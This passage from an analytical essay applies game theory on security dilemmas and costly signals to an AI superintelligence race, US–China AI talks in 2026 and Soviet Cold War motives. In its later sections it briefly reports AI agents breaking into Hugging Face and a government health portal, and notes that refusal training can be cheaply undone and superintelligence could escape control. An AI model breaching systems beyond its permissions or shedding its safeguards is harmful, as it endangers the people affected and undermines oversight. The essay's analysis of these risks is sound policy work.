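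The boom's effect on R − T matters for greedy states too. Consider a greedy state that values exploitation at 5 and mutual cooperation at 4. If only mutual cooperation brings the boom, these values become 5 and 21, and the state has the same preferences as a security seeker. If an exploiter gets the boom too, they become 22 and 21, and the state is as greedy as before. Drexler's hope that wealth will restrain greedy states and the hope that it will calm frightened ones therefore both depend largely on whether an aggressor would forfeit the boom. Frightened states would also have to believe that their rivals expected aggressors to forfeit it.

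A larger boom would help if it came only through cooperation. One worth 170 would lower the threshold to about 0.10. But a government whose wants are quickly satisfied may value a thousandfold boom hardly more than a hundredfold one, and it may fear conquest just as much.

### Security seekers who doubt each other

The threshold applies to the chance that a rival will cooperate, and even a security seeker may not cooperate if it suspects the other state of being greedy. In Kydd's two-sided version of the problem, each state is unsure both of its rival's type and of what its rival thinks of it.

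Suppose 96% of the states that B might be facing are security seekers, just above the 95% threshold. B could cooperate if it were sure that all the security seekers would too. But suppose 2% of them will arm because they wrongly believe that B is greedy. The chance that B's rival cooperates is then 0.96 × 0.98, or about 94%, which is below the threshold. B therefore arms, although only 4% of the states it might face are greedy, and any security seeker that foresees this has a reason to arm too.

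*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how far such fear can spread. In its model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. A state gains a small advantage if it alone builds and suffers a large loss if only its rival does. The greedy states are the few whose costs are so low that they build regardless of what they expect the other to do.

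Suppose the advantage is worth 0.1, the loss is 12, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. One state in a hundred has a cost below 0.1 and will certainly build. Every other state must therefore allow for at least a 1% chance of facing a new weapon, which makes building worthwhile for the 2.2% of states with costs below about 0.22. Once states allow for a 2.2% chance, 3.6% of them will build, then 5.3%, and so on. By the eighteenth step every state builds, although 99% of them would have preferred that nobody did. Each government can work through all the steps in advance, so no time passes between them.

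Fear spreads this way only if enough states have intermediate costs of arming. If 1% of states had costs below 0.1 and all the others had costs between 5 and 10, fear wouldn't spread, because a 1% risk isn't enough to make a state with a cost of 5 arm. Baliga and Sjöström point out that fear can't spread this way in Kydd's model either, because it has only two types of state. When greedy states are rare enough, his security seekers have no reason to arm. So the number of greedy states may matter less than the number of *nearly* greedy ones, which would arm at a slight provocation. Real governments differ by degrees in how readily they arm, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's model, but nobody knows how many are nearly greedy.

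### Can talking help?

Every state would like its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so every state has a reason to claim to be peaceful, and such claims would usually be hard to believe. Baliga and Sjöström find an exception when greedy states are very rare. They divide states into the very tough, which include the greedy ones, the fairly tough, which would rather do whatever the rival does, and normal states, which are reluctant to arm.

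Before deciding whether to arm, each state announces that it is a hawk or a dove. Normal states say "dove" because they want to avoid an arms race. Very tough states also say "dove", hoping to arm against a rival that doesn't. Fairly tough states say "hawk" because they most want to know what the rival will do. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other isn't greedy. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal states hold back and very tough ones arm.

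The announcements work because they separate the fairly tough states from the normal ones. Without the fairly tough states in between, fear can't spread from the few greedy states to everyone else. A normal state that hears "dove" will occasionally be deceived, but greedy states are so rare that the risk is acceptable.

Governments have used each kind of talk. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year, and Germany refused. In a 1935 naval agreement, Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet, which he later abandoned. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's approach an insincere dovish strategy. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control talks with it. It is less clear that governments choose their tone for the reasons in the model, and Hitler was not a rare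 exception whom the British could accept the risk of meeting.

The political scientists Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic about talk. In their model, neither state need be greedy, because the two are unsure of the offense-defense balance. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defense does, and each state makes its own estimate of the balance.

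Each state's estimate can be treated as a score that is positive when defence has the advantage. Each state knows that its rival's score is within 1 point of its own and is equally likely to be higher or lower. States with very low scores are sure that attacking would benefit them, so they arm. Suppose there were a lowest score at which any state would cooperate. A state with that score would know there is an even chance that its rival's score is lower, in which case the rival will arm, so the chance that the rival cooperates is at most a half. If the trust threshold is 0.67, that isn't enough, and the state should arm too. The same argument applies to any proposed lowest score, so both states arm even when both scores strongly favour defence.

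A state with a score of 4 is certain that defence has the advantage, certain that its rival is certain of this, and certain that its rival knows the state itself is certain. It stops being certain a few layers further on, and in the model that is enough to prevent cooperation. Real leaders do not reason through endless layers, and Acharya and Ramsay present the layers as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them.

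They also find many cases in which talking doesn't help. If only one state can speak, no finite list of possible messages makes cooperation possible, because a state that intends to arm would always send whichever message was most likely to make its rival cooperate. They think their assumptions fit the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure whether attack or defence had the advantage. They don't think the assumptions fit the period before the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

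Their threshold has the same form as Kydd's, and their conclusion depends on the threshold being above a half. In the table of booms, a boom worth slightly more than 17 would push it below a half if the boom came only through mutual cooperation. Cooperation would then be possible again but not guaranteed, because two states that each expect the other to arm would still both arm.

### How often do harmless states fight each other?

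Kydd himself is fairly optimistic. His central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They can do so with costly signals, which are acts that a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate. In a 2005 book he concluded that "tragic spirals between security seekers" are probably a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as states become better informed.

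Most conflicts could involve a greedy state even if most states are security seekers. Suppose 70% of states are security seekers and pairs form at random. Both states are security seekers in 49% of pairs, and at least one is greedy in the other 51%. If every pair with a greedy member ends up in conflict, along with one in ten of the other pairs, only about 9% of conflicts are between security seekers. A government in a conflict should then suspect that its rival is greedy.

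Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, object that this conclusion comes from a model in which states meet only once. When they meet repeatedly, a single misread action can set off a long period of hostility. If A behaves peacefully but B mistakes this for an attack, B retaliates. A doesn't know about the mistake, so the retaliation looks like unprovoked aggression. They argue that conflicts between harmless states can remain fairly common even as misreadings become extremely rare.

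Bayesian updating explains part of this apparent paradox. Suppose B believes that greedy states always behave aggressively, that security seekers never do, and that there is a 1% chance A is greedy. B also knows that it misreads a peaceful act as aggressive 1% of the time. If B sees what looks like aggression, it should raise its estimate that A is greedy to about 50%. If B misreads only one peaceful act in a thousand, it should raise the estimate to 91%. Better intelligence therefore leads B to make fewer mistakes but to trust each one more, and over a long enough relationship it will probably make at least one.

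In 2022 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told a security conference that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, said that Taiwan's independence movement and "outside forces" were trying to change the status quo. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to illustrate how each side can regard its own conduct as steady and the other's as an escalation. But a government bent on changing the status quo would make the same claims.

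### Testing the model on people

People may not reason as these models require. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model of reassurance in a laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions from 321 participants, almost all undergraduates.

In each game the computer paired two players at random and made each either "benign", with a security seeker's preferences, or "hostile", with a greedy state's. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. They then played two rounds, choosing each time whether to cooperate. In the second round a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 if neither cooperated and nothing if exploited. For a single round, these payoffs imply a trust threshold of 0.5. Hostile players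 earned $1 for exploiting the other, $0.67 for mutual cooperation and the same as benign players otherwise.

The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, which varied from game to game. Between rounds, each player guessed the other's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and said how confident they were. Kydd's theory predicts that benign players will identify each other most easily when the first-round stakes are moderate. If the stakes are tiny, hostile players lose little by pretending to be benign, and if they are huge, benign players won't take the risk.

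That pattern appeared, with benign players making fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Cooperation was therefore better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often at moderate stakes.

But benign pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. They should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes that Yoder and Haynes tried. Averaged over all levels of trust, their success rate never rose much above 40%. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, it peaked at 54%. When the chance was one-third, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate at moderate stakes. Initial mistrust made a large difference in the laboratory, although Kydd had claimed that security seekers can reassure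 each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

Many players seem to have been too suspicious. In settings where benign players should have cooperated in the first round, given how the other participants really behaved, 43.4% of them refused. In one such setting, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and refusing earned $0.65. Those who refused guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated, and they gave less weight to a cooperative move when they saw one. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave.

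Suspicious players also make cooperation less sensible for everybody else. Suppose two-thirds of players are benign, hostile players never cooperate, and 43.4% of the benign ones refuse to cooperate. In a single round, the chance of meeting someone who cooperates is then 38%, below the 50% threshold for cooperating, so a rational benign player should refuse too. A few security seekers who assume the worst can discourage cooperation as much as a few more greedy states would.

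If benign pairs of states failed 46% of the time, as these players did in their best conditions, those pairs would account for about 31% of conflicts in the earlier example with 70% security seekers, rather than 9%. That would be more than the small proportion Kydd describes.

It is hard to know how far this applies to governments. Officials have more experience than students, and Yoder and Haynes grant that they might behave more rationally. Governments also have years of contact with their rivals, while these players met strangers for two rounds. But a government that trusts the wrong rival could be invaded, while a player who trusted the wrong person in the second round lost only $0.33 compared with mutual refusal.

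### A race for superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same kind of reasoning to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some Americans argue that the United States must build it before China does. Their argument assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

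Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make racing disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. An AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every army would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that the other will. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

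The payoffs printed for the game contradict its description. A state that holds back alone gets 2 and one that races alone gets 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. With those two numbers swapped, R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the trust threshold is 1/9. A state should then hold back even if it thinks its rival is almost 89% likely to race.

That tolerance is so high partly because S is set only slightly below P. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman say that a state would count being at the total mercy of an adversary as a worst case, equal to human extinction. With S = −100, the threshold is 0.93. If the race itself is nearly as bad, with P = −90, the threshold falls back to 0.56. So the case for holding back requires both a large reward for restraint and governments that believe racing is almost as bad as losing.

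They give an example that shows how demanding this can be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would be just as bad. The United States races because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. But if it put the total danger of its own project at 40%, counting war and a coup as well as loss of control, it would hold back if it were more than 60% sure.

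All this applies to states that only want to survive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they assume this without arguing for it, because they want to criticise the case for racing on its own terms. That is a fair way to answer someone who says the United States must race purely for safety, but it doesn't show that an agreement would hold, because one party might be greedy. They suggest that rivals could build trust by showing they are reliably rational, but a rational greedy state will break an agreement whenever it expects to gain from doing so.

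The danger might still restrain some greedy states. Suppose such a state values restraint at 10 and disaster at 0, and its project has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. It will race only if it values domination at more than about 16.7. A greedy state will therefore hold back, as a state that wants only security would, if its greed is mild enough or the danger is clear enough.

Inspection could also help, even if it didn't reveal anyone's motives. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that rivals could easily see them, and so distinct from ordinary business that inspectors would learn few other secrets. They accept that spreading the training over many sites, or finding more efficient algorithms, would make such a project easier to hide. In the example where conquest is worth −16, suppose that 80% of the time inspectors catch a cheat early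 enough for the other state to arm. The expected loss from misplaced trust then falls by 80%, and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.78.

Because Katzke and Futerman define a state's interests by its survival, their model leaves out the wealth that superintelligence might create. If holding back means going without that wealth, the boom raises the payoffs for racing but not for cooperating. Adding 17 to T and P in the corrected payoffs makes racing alone worth 19, while mutual restraint is worth only 10. A government with no wish to dominate anyone would then have a greedy state's preferences. If the two states could build superintelligence slowly together and share what it produced, R would rise to 27 and they would be back in a trust dilemma. But the threshold would be 0.69 instead of 0.11, because a state that held back while the other raced would lose its own boom.

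## Can a state prove that it means no harm, and would abundance make that harder?

A security seeker whose rival doesn't quite trust it can try to give evidence of its motives. A promise of peace is weak evidence, because a greedy state would make the same promise. Reassurance, or persuading a rival that one doesn't intend to attack or dominate it, therefore usually takes a costly signal.

### A signal that only one type would send

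Suppose state A owns a fleet of landing ships, and state B lies across a narrow strait. If B came to trust A, the two could end their arms race. That would be worth 3 units to A if A is a security seeker and 5 if A is greedy, because a greedy A would save the same money and could also surprise B later. By scrapping the ships, a security seeker would lose 2 units, since it keeps them only for emergencies, while a greedy state would lose 8, since it needs them for conquest. So scrapping the ships to win B's trust would leave a security seeker 1 unit better off and a greedy state 3 units worse off. If B knows roughly how each type values the fleet, the scrapping is strong evidence that A is harmless.

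An expensive gesture doesn't by itself prove that a state means no harm. If A burned 2 units of its own money in front of B's ambassador to win B's trust, a security seeker would come out 1 unit ahead and a greedy state 3, so both types would do it. If A had to burn 4 units, only the greedy state would. A costly signal works when it hurts the greedy state more than the security seeker, and by enough to outweigh the greedy state's larger gain from B's trust.

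Many gestures are risks that seriously harm a state only if its rival exploits them. Under Kydd's condition, such gestures reassure a rival only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Suppose A and B simultaneously choose whether to hold back on arms for a trial period, and later make the same choice permanently. The payoffs match those of the earlier trade example: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for exploiting a restrained rival (5 for a greedy state), 2 for mutual arming and 0 for being exploited. Security seekers hold back in the trial, and continue only if the rival held back too. A greedy A might also hold back at first, to win B's trust and exploit it later.

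The table gives the lowest chance that B is a security seeker at which each type of A would hold back in the trial.

| Stakes in the trial, relative to the later choice | Security seeker holds back | Greedy state pretends |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 15% | 13% |
| Half | 29% | 29% |
| Equal | 40% | 50% |
| Double | 50% | 80% |

In the top row, the greedy state is more willing than the security seeker to risk holding back, so restraint is not evidence of good motives. In the bottom two rows, Kydd's condition holds. If A thinks there is a 45% chance that B is a security seeker and the stakes are equal, A will hold back only if A is a security seeker, so B learns A's type.

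Kydd's claim that even very mistrustful security seekers can reassure each other does not hold in this example. A trial reveals motives only if its stakes are more than half those of the later choice, and a security seeker won't risk that much unless it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its rival is also a security seeker.

Some doubt about the rival can help, though. Kyle Haynes and Brandon Yoder, who ran the laboratory experiment at Purdue, have also modelled reassurance when each side is unsure of the other, and they argue that one side's uncertainty can offset the other's. A conciliatory gesture is better evidence of good intentions when the rival might take advantage of it. In the trial, if A were certain that B was harmless, a greedy A would run no risk by pretending to be harmless too, and it would do so whenever the trial's stakes were less than three times those of the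 later choice. If A thought B was as likely to be greedy as not, a greedy A would not pretend in any trial with higher stakes than the later choice.

### Signals at home

If A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B is a security seeker, no trial will work, whatever its size. Political scientists have recently extended the theory to domestic policy, which may avoid this problem because what a state loses by a decision at home depends much less on what its rival does.

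In the same example, winning B's trust is now worth 0.4 to a security seeker (a 20% chance of getting 4 instead of 2) and 0.6 to a greedy state (a 20% chance of getting 5 instead of 2). Suppose A can stop teaching its schoolchildren that B's northern province is rightfully theirs. Doing so lowers a security seeker's payoff by 0.3, because nationalists complain, and a greedy state's by 1, because it will want popular support for a war. Only the security seeker therefore makes the change, and B can't exploit it by arming.

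Domestic policy can signal a government's intentions abroad only if what it wants at home is linked to what it wants abroad. That link does not have to involve liberal values. Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West with a liberal measure, the release of dissidents. But when Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Egyptian communists in 1958, American officials who had compared him to Hitler months earlier began repairing relations. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, economic reforms that the new rulers imposed from above revived Washington's faith in its ally.

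Trust grew in all these cases, so they can't show how often such measures fail. Nasser's crackdown is also better evidence that he wouldn't side with Moscow than that he wanted nothing from his neighbours. And a ruler who fears for his regime may find it as hard to free dissidents as a greedy ruler would, even if he wants no territory, so a foreign government that treated repression as a sign of greed would misjudge him.

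### Promising restraint before a decisive lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a harder case, in which the United States seems likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They say it is not at all clear that such a lead is possible, but a rival that expected one might launch a preventive war. So they ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use the lead to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling".

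They answer the objection that this would be a concession to adversaries by pointing out that the United States would benefit too, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They also note that the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than victory.

Reassurance is harder here for two reasons. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A acts under constraint today, but B needs to know what A will do when nobody can resist it. The penalties that restrain A today may also be too small to matter then. The second is the type-shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a state's type is fixed, but power itself may change what a state wants. Rosato's doubts about any state's future intentions are therefore especially serious for one about to enter a situation no government has ever been in.

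Patell and Guest divide costly signals into four kinds, according to when the state bears the cost and whether keeping its promise changes that cost.

| Kind of signal | When the state bears the cost | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Spending money on a gesture |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Upkeep of a base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later | The state avoids the cost | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
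| Reducible cost | Now | The state recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that it forfeits by attacking |

Sunk and installment costs fail for the same reason as the bonfire of money. Suppose A would lose 50 units in a preventive war, whatever its type. A restrained A would pay up to 50 to avert the war. An aggressive A that expected to gain another 100 by dominating everyone afterwards would pay up to 150, so it would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make. Because the state has to pay whether or not it later attacks, the payment gives it no reason to hold back once it has the lead.

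Tying hands works better in principle, since it penalizes a state only if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that the prospect of public disapproval can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with a decisive lead may not need to deal with them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by breaking its word, because ruling as a tyrant would mean giving up the chance to be a widely admired source of prosperity, but they doubt that this loss would be enough.

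A could signal restraint through reducible costs, which don't rely on anyone's disapproval. For example, it could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them if A kept its promise and hand them over if A attacked. Patell and Guest rate this among the more promising signals, although it is almost untried as a way of showing restraint. The deposit would have to be larger than A's gain from attacking, and the third party would have to be beyond A's reach, because a state able to overrun every rival could probably seize the deposit.

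### How growth cheapens a pledge

Patell and Guest remark in passing that if AI brings massive growth, sums that are very large today may come to seem trivial. This matters a lot for the hope that abundance will bring peace.

Suppose A deposits half of its present national wealth. On the logarithmic scale, it would lose 0.69 units of utility if it forfeited the deposit today, but only 0.0005 if it forfeited the same sum after its wealth had grown a thousandfold. With the steeper curve (η = 2), the loss falls from 1 to about 0.0000005. So the steeply diminishing returns that best support Drexler's case for sharing the pie also make a pledge of money nearly worthless, after such growth, as proof that A means no harm.

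A could pledge a share of its future wealth instead of a fixed sum. In Drexler's thousandfold example, A would have to forfeit more than 400 of the 500 units it gets from an equal split to make a grab for 900 unprofitable. A can't deposit that wealth before the boom because it doesn't exist yet, and after the boom A may have no reason to deposit it. The pledge would also work least well when B most needs it, because a greedy state that wants to rule its neighbours may not care about losing 400 units. One that wants only riches is nearly content with 500 anyway.

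Growth also weakens signals that a state sends by giving up weapons. Scrapping the landing ships was convincing because a greedy A would lose 8 units by doing so. If automated shipyards could replace the whole fleet in a month, the loss might be only 1 unit, and a greedy A would scrap the ships to gain trust worth 5. B would then have to watch the shipyards as well as the ships, and perhaps the factories that build shipyards.

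A signal should still be convincing if A gives up something that growth can't replace. An island base that commands the strait would be just as scarce after the economy had grown a thousandfold, so handing it over would still be a greater loss for a greedy state than for a security seeker. But a security seeker may need the island for its own defence, and few governments give up territory to show that they mean no harm.

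### Removing the option

A state could try to make itself unable to attack, instead of making an attack expensive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might ensure that its AI systems couldn't design overwhelming weapons, or that they would refuse to help even if their operators ordered them to. If rivals were sure of this, they would have nothing to fear from the systems, even if American aims later changed. A foreclosure guarantee would therefore solve both the power-shift and the type-shift problems.

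Nobody can give such a guarantee yet. Developers can't reliably stop users from getting AI systems to do forbidden things, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. Rivals would need to confirm that the systems they know about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. A system that never worked on weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could use to build them. A harmless system might also help build a harmful successor, unless each generation refused to build a next one without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this remedy could itself be dangerous, since the ability to make an AI system's principles permanent could make bad ones permanent too, and might prevent people from correcting a system that had gone wrong.

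Patell and Guest suggest weaker steps for the near future. An AI developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how its models should behave. Hardware that limits what chips can do might also help, though it may take several years to develop. Diplomats' private assurances are easy to give, but repeating them at regular meetings gives a rival some protection against a change in intentions. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough.

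### Why some doubt helps the reassurer

All this assumes the rival is sure the United States will get a decisive lead. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible under realistic uncertainty, because a rival may doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to harm anybody.

In the earlier sabotage example, B would hold back as long as it thought the chance of losing 100 units to conquest was under 20%. If B were certain that A was about to gain a decisive lead, A would have to convince B that the chance of A using it for conquest was under 20%. Now suppose B thinks there is only a 50% chance that such a lead is possible, and a 60% chance that A will get one if it is. The chance of A gaining the lead is then 30%, so even a fairly suspicious B will hold back unless it thinks A is more than 67% likely to use the lead for conquest.

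A promise may not need to last forever, because B may expect to catch up or find some other protection. If A has a 3% chance of turning greedy each year, as assumed earlier, the chance that it stays harmless is 86% over five years, compared with 54% over twenty.

But these doubts may not last. As AI improves and A's lead becomes clear, B might raise both its estimates to 90%, and A would then have to bring the chance that it would abuse its lead below 25%. Reassurance is easiest while the danger still seems remote, but governments have the least reason to attempt it then.

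### Paying the rival to stay calm

A state that can't prove its motives can still make peace more attractive to its rival. According to the editors' summary in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller's typology of ways to avert attacks on AI projects includes stronger defences, threats of punishment, and "reassuring and rewarding". The last category covers inducements such as openness about one's own programme and agreements to share technology. Sharing the wealth that AI produces would be another such inducement.

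Shared wealth would mainly satisfy rivals that are greedy for wealth. It doesn't make a frightened rival any safer, though it does give that rival something to lose. If A sent B benefits worth 10 units, and B would forfeit them by attacking, B would tolerate a 30% chance of being conquered instead of 20%. The effect would fade as B grew rich from its own machines. B would also have to believe that A would keep sending the benefits after it no longer needed B's restraint, which is the same promise that A couldn't make credible before.

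Sharing technology more directly addresses a security seeker's fear of falling behind. In the earlier example, B had 400 units of forces and needed about 667 to be safe from A, and A's technology might let B close that gap. The offer would also be a costly signal, since a state that planned to dominate B would be reluctant to help it catch up. But a greedy B would take the technology and might use it against A or a weaker neighbour, so a security-seeking A needs some confidence that B isn't greedy before it can safely make the offer.

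If a state is open about its own programme, security-seeking states would benefit most, because they want to know that no attack is coming. A greedy state would gain little except a better idea of where to strike.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though they have not yet exchanged anything as demanding as these measures. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first discussion in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. On September 25 the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The announcement also included another exchange by November and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese State Council announced the same arrangement the next day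 as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, prints both statements.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on November 10 that he expected the American and Chinese governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said that one aim of the dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

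The incident channel could help keep an accident from starting a conflict, even if neither government trusted the other's motives. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might think it was an attack and retaliate, starting the kind of long hostility that Acemoglu and Wolitzky model. A prompt warning might prevent this, but only if Beijing believed the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim the attack was an accident.

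Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do it. As of November 17, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

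Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

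Even a written version would reveal little about motives. A government bent on conquest wants obedient weapons as much as a frightened one does, so both could make the promise sincerely. The agreement might still prevent an accidental war, which would be a good reason to write it down.

The US Commerce Department made the week's bigger decision on November 16, three days before the summit, when it tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Either a security-seeking state or one that wanted to dominate could honestly say this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results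 of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can support.

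## Did Soviet expansion come from fear or ambition?

Governments rarely see a rival's secret papers in time to use them, but Cold War historians can read some Soviet ones because Russia and other former Soviet republics opened part of their archives after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By early 1948, communist governments that answered to Joseph Stalin ruled nearly all of Eastern Europe, and his wartime alliance with Britain and the United States had fallen apart. Stalin may have wanted a barrier against another invasion like Germany's in 1941, which began a war that killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. He may instead have wanted more territory and influence than any barrier required.

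### Three accounts from before the archives opened

Until the Soviet Union fell, Western writers had little reliable information about what its leaders thought. They studied speeches, newspaper editorials and the order in which officials stood on the podium, or, according to The New York Review of Books, deduced Soviet policy from Marxist principles.

The orthodox account blames the Cold War on Soviet expansion. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. defended it in *Origins of the Cold War* (1967), arguing that Leninist doctrine led Soviet leaders to see any capitalist state as a threat simply because it existed, so no American policy could have won Stalin's trust. On his account, the expansion came from fear, but a government that feels safe only when no other kind of government exists will behave much like a greedy one.

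William Appleman Williams blamed the United States for the Cold War in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (1959), the founding work of the revisionist school. According to Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005), in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?*, he held that the basic cause was America's pursuit of an "Open Door" world, in which every country would have to accept free enterprise on Washington's terms. Revisionists see the Soviet Union as half destroyed by the Second World War and mostly reacting to American pressure.

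John Lewis Gaddis described a third position in a 1983 article, *The Emerging Post-Revisionist Synthesis on the Origins of the Cold War*. He agreed with the revisionists that the United States had built a kind of empire, used its wealth as a political weapon and exaggerated the Soviet danger to its own public. But he thought it had acted for security rather than to rescue capitalism, and that many Western Europeans had invited it in. He saw Stalin as an insecure opportunist with no timetable for world revolution.

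### New files, old quarrel

Gaddis moved much of the way back towards the orthodox account in *We Now Know* (1997), after the first Soviet documents appeared. According to American Diplomacy's *Review of We Now Know* (1999), he thought some rivalry would have arisen anyway, but that it took the form it did mainly because Stalin equated security with territory and saw conciliation as weakness. Prospect's *Cold war closure* observes that Gaddis differs from the original orthodox writers more in method than in argument, since he claims support from the adversaries' own documents.

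Melvyn Leffler, whose *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) is a standard history of Truman's foreign policy, replied that Gaddis had blamed Stalin without looking closely at what Stalin did. Leffler thought the new documents showed leaders who cared mainly about their borders, the balance of power and staying in office. He did not think American officials had invented the danger. In an interview with Ferris in *New Perspectives on the Cold War*, he said the conflict took shape when a sense of ideological rivalry merged with fear of Soviet power, which Western estimates greatly exaggerated.

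The Russian historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov thought that ideology and power both motivated Soviet leaders. In *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War*, they describe a "revolutionary-imperial" outlook, in which these leaders inherited the tsars' idea of Russia as a great power and the Marxist expectation of world revolution. Each gave them a reason to expand, though Zubok and Pleshakov also think Stalin hoped to avoid a confrontation with the West.

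The most recent of the large archival histories puts recognition at the centre. Radchenko, in *To Run the World* (2024), argues that Soviet leaders wanted the United States to accept them as equals, and that this wish clashed with their claim to lead a global revolution. In an earlier lecture, Radchenko (2017), in *Bullies*, gave the example of Libya, then an Italian colony, where Stalin asked for a trusteeship in 1945. Libya was of no use to Soviet defence or the Soviet economy, Radchenko says, but great powers had colonies in Africa. (A base on the Mediterranean would have had some military value, so he may be a little too quick to dismiss it.)

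In the terms used here, the Soviet Union that Zubok and Pleshakov describe is both greedy and insecure. Radchenko's is greedy too, because it seeks prestige, which isn't the same as safety. But a state that wants recognition may be easy to satisfy. For example, after Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to much of what Stalin wanted in Asia and Eastern Europe, Stalin declined to help the Greek communists in their civil war and signed a treaty with Mao Zedong's enemy, Chiang Kai-shek.

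### Iran and the Turkish Straits, 1945–46

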